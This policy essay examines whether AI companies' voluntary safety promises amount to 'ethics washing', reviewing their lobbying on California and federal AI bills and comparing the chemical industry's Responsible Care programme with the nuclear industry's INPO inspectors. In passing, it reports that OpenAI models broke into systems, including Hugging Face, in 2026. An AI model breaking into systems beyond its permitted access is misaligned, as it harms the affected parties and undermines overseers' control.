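Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology had turned to ethics as an "easy" alternative. At one conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal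 basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, similarly associates ethics washing with self-regulation and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior", but also warns against "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics because companies have misused the word.

Applied to AI companies, the charge has three premises:

1. Companies gain from looking responsible.
2. Their promises cost them little.
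3. The promises delay or weaken laws that would cost them more.

The charge depends most on the third premise, because an easy promise that makes a company look good does little harm unless it replaces something better.

### What companies gain and what they pay

Companies almost certainly gain something from looking responsible. Nash found that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI companies have a similar problem. According to Thomas, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. But a gain in reputation doesn't count against a promise, because the public can benefit too, as diners do when a restaurant keeps its kitchen clean to protect its name.

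The second premise does not hold in general, because the costs vary too much. A reward scheme for finding flaws is cheap, but the extra monitoring and the delays of 2026 were not. Expensive promises may, however, be less likely to last. Anthropic gave up its stopping rule partly because it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas). Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release.

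### What the companies told legislators

Companies' responses to proposed laws are the best evidence on whether promises hold back the law. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to have safety protocols, which the state's attorney general could enforce. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The letter included the voluntary commitments of 2023 among its examples of what the federal government was already doing.

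OpenAI used a promise as part of an argument against a law, which is close to what the critics describe. It also made the promises sound more official than they were when it mistakenly wrote that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which it said included the commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, and this one came three months after the commitments, as OpenAI noted elsewhere in the same letter.

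OpenAI had a reasonable argument for preferring federal rules. Federal agencies have most of the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and states would compete with them for the few experts. But Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models, so in practice the choice was between a state law and no law at all.

Wiener had already made concessions to the industry, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping a proposed state regulator (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but Newsom vetoed it. There is no evidence that OpenAI's reference to its promises influenced him.

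A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to back Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, according to KQED. OpenAI instead suggested to Newsom that California consider developers compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or were working with CAISI, the federal testing centre. Work with CAISI is voluntary, so the proposal would have let a voluntary arrangement replace a legal duty.

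Legislators weakened SB 53 before it became law. Several business groups had opposed the bill or demanded changes. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure, and required confidential summaries for the state instead. This exemption looks worse since OpenAI's break-ins of summer 2026, which involved unreleased models.

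### Asking for regulation while resisting it

By 2026 the dispute was largely about whether Congress should override the states. In June OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework based on state laws, including New York's RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections. The president's donations are not company policy, but a New York legislator who had voted for the RAISE Act could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI wanted federal law to build on the act or override it.

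A bipartisan bill published that month, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required leading developers to be audited twice a year. Unions and consumer groups objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that six days after the bill's release, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law that included independent safety tests.

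OpenAI and Anthropic also backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill in July. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's version included none of these provisions.

Meanwhile, both companies were publicly asking for regulation. In June their chief executives and the head of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for safeguards against AI-designed biological weapons, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. By mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier models, and The Next Web compares the three plans in *AI’s fiercest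 rivals just agreed on one thing*. Amodei wanted an agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Hassabis wanted the industry-funded body he modelled on FINRA, and Altman wanted an international forum like the one for nuclear energy.

AI companies were still calling for regulation in December, when Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios' view that the companies were admitting they did not trust themselves or one another. Political Wire suggested another explanation, that the companies wanted rules that would protect their market position.

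One test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports a rule that would make it do something new and has a real chance of passing. Calling for a federal law commits a company to little when Congress is unlikely to pass one, and in June Semafor reported that the prospects for any AI bill that year were shrinking. Support for a strict state bill is better evidence of sincerity. By this test, Anthropic's record is fairly good and OpenAI's is much weaker. The third premise therefore fits some companies better than others, and nobody has shown that promises alone stopped an AI law.

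Voluntary promises can take the place of regulation, as they did for coal ash in the United States. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, set up after the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, described how American electricity companies opposed regulation of the toxic ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead. The federal environmental regulator stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

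### The case for promising first

Defenders of voluntary promises can argue that they can be in place sooner than laws. Companies agreed to the 2023 commitments within about three months of their first meeting with Biden and Harris. California's law took effect two and a half years after the commitments. If everyone had waited for a law, the companies would have had no common public promises to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, or to protect model weights, while models were improving very quickly.

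A published promise also gives staff, journalists and campaigners something definite to cite. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published them. A company that had made no promises could not have been accused of breaking them, however careless it was. Critics who treat every promise as public relations may encourage companies to publish less.

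Promises can also make laws easier to pass. Wiener argued that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", according to the California State Senate. A company that has already published a safety framework can't easily claim that writing one is impossible, and it has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. The Seoul promise became law this way in California and New York, which is good evidence that voluntary promises don't always hold back regulation.

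A promise can help a law pass, but it can also limit how much the law demands, because legislators may copy the promise's weaknesses too. They did this when they let each developer write its own framework.

In Wagner's view, an ethical commitment is serious rather than empty if it involves outsiders early and regularly, allows independent oversight, explains how the company made its decisions and justifies the values it chose. It also doesn't replace people's rights, and it states what happens if it conflicts with the law. The 2026 White House accord does well on oversight if its auditors turn out to be independent, but badly on involving outsiders, since executives and officials reportedly settled the text in about a week.

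### What the promises leave out

Even a kept promise can draw attention away from other harms. None of the joint pledges that companies made at the White House or in Seoul limits energy use, protects jobs or restrains the market power of the largest companies. These omissions are consistent with the emphasis on safety and risk that Wilfley and colleagues found in OpenAI's public documents.

Data & Society objected in 2026 that a working group the White House was considering would reportedly include only government and industry, leaving out unions, consumer groups, independent researchers and the communities that AI affects. The philosopher Daniela Tafani argues that technology companies talk about "science fiction" instead of structural injustice, which would be expensive for them to fix, and that they replace law with self-regulation.

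Tafani's account fits the 2026 accord, which omits bias and privacy, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI suggested that states should make rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. The company used everyday harms to steer legislators away from frontier risks, the reverse of what Tafani describes. Companies may prefer to talk about whichever risks the current bill doesn't cover.

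It also makes sense to treat severe risks separately. Thomas argues that catastrophic harms may be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so a court that judges them afterwards comes too late. A court can order an employer to stop using software that rejects applicants because of their race, and to compensate them, but it can't do much about an engineered epidemic. This justifies testing a few models before release, but not neglecting discrimination, which is already happening and which ordinary law can address.

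A legislature can deal with both. The two conflict when someone offers frontier rules in exchange for weakening other protections, as critics of the Great American AI Act feared.

Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, adds that criticising AI can let people avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. For example, an employer who lets a model reject job applicants can't blame the model's developer alone.

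### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry promised good behaviour after losing the public's trust, decades before AI companies did the same. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

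The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. It required companies to follow these practices but not to achieve particular results. One code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could do by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

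In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped members improve faster.

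*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants over a longer period and adjusted for firms' choice to join. It found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. For comparison, pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

One explanation is that the programme acted as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If clean and dirty companies are both members, outsiders can't tell them apart, and a dirty company has less reason to improve. The same could happen in AI if customers treat any published safety framework as proof of care. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could point to real progress, and the problem showed only when they were compared with non-members.

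Third-party audits did not obviously solve the problem. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo them, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). But after certification began in 2005, emissions from members' plants did not start to fall measurably faster than those from other plants. An auditor can confirm that a company has a programme for reducing waste without checking how much waste it has cut. Auditors of AI companies could make the same mistake if they check only that a safety team exists.

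### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear companies did better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes a utility chief's warning to his peers that each of them was "a hostage of every other", because an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

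INPO sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Around 2010, according to the oil spill commission, teams of about 20 people examined each of the country's 66 sites every two years, and each inspection took five or six weeks. INPO then graded the site from one to five. Once a year, its president showed the grades at a meeting of the chief executives, and those with poor grades had to explain them there. Plants with good grades also paid less for insurance.

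The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, faced its hardest early test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. The owner resisted for years. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

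The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns have become rarer. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, give much of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. They also credit changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and payment schemes that rewarded reliability. Researchers can't compare INPO's members with similar American plants outside it, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it.

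The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) offers a useful precedent for handling secrecy in AI audits. It first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and Rees, quoted by Taylor and Wolak, found that the inspectors were "pulling their punches". It later gave each report only to the plant's owner, and its former head, James Ellis, said this made discussions more candid. The public still didn't see the reports, but INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. A confidential inspection can therefore protect the public if somebody with the power to act learns the result.

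### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO, around 2010 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checked itself | Inspectors, many on loan from other plants | Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| Pressure on a poor performer | Mostly persuasion | Other chief executives, insurance costs and the regulator | No penalty under the accord; fines under some laws |
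| Government power behind the scheme | The regulator had no part in enforcing it | The NRC could close a plant | No agency enforces the accord |
| Competition between members | For customers | Limited, as utilities mostly served their own regions | Intense |
| Technical secrets | Some | Few | Many |
| Size | About 180 companies | 26 utilities | Perhaps a dozen frontier developers |

AI has few developers to inspect, which helps, but the other conditions are less promising. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) attributes INPO's being hard to copy partly to the fact that nuclear utilities compete little, use nearly identical technology and have no trade secrets. Their engineers could therefore advise one another without either utility losing customers, whereas an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI might learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

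It is also doubtful that an accident at one AI company would threaten the others. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can replace nuclear power with other electricity, so one accident threatens the whole nuclear industry. Before 2008, banks had less to fear from one another's mistakes because people considered finance essential. So far AI looks more like finance, since OpenAI still released the stronger Astra after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

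Government pressure is the condition that could change fastest. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's conclusion that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. The NRC's power helped INPO because plant owners knew that ignoring the inspectors could lead to a shutdown. The US government has already shut down Anthropic's frontier models once, but the public couldn't see the rules it acted under, so a developer could not know that good conduct would protect it.

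The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. It also warned against letting one organisation both write safety standards and lobby for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both, and an industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI lobbies as well as setting safety standards, this is likely to weaken its standards in the same way.
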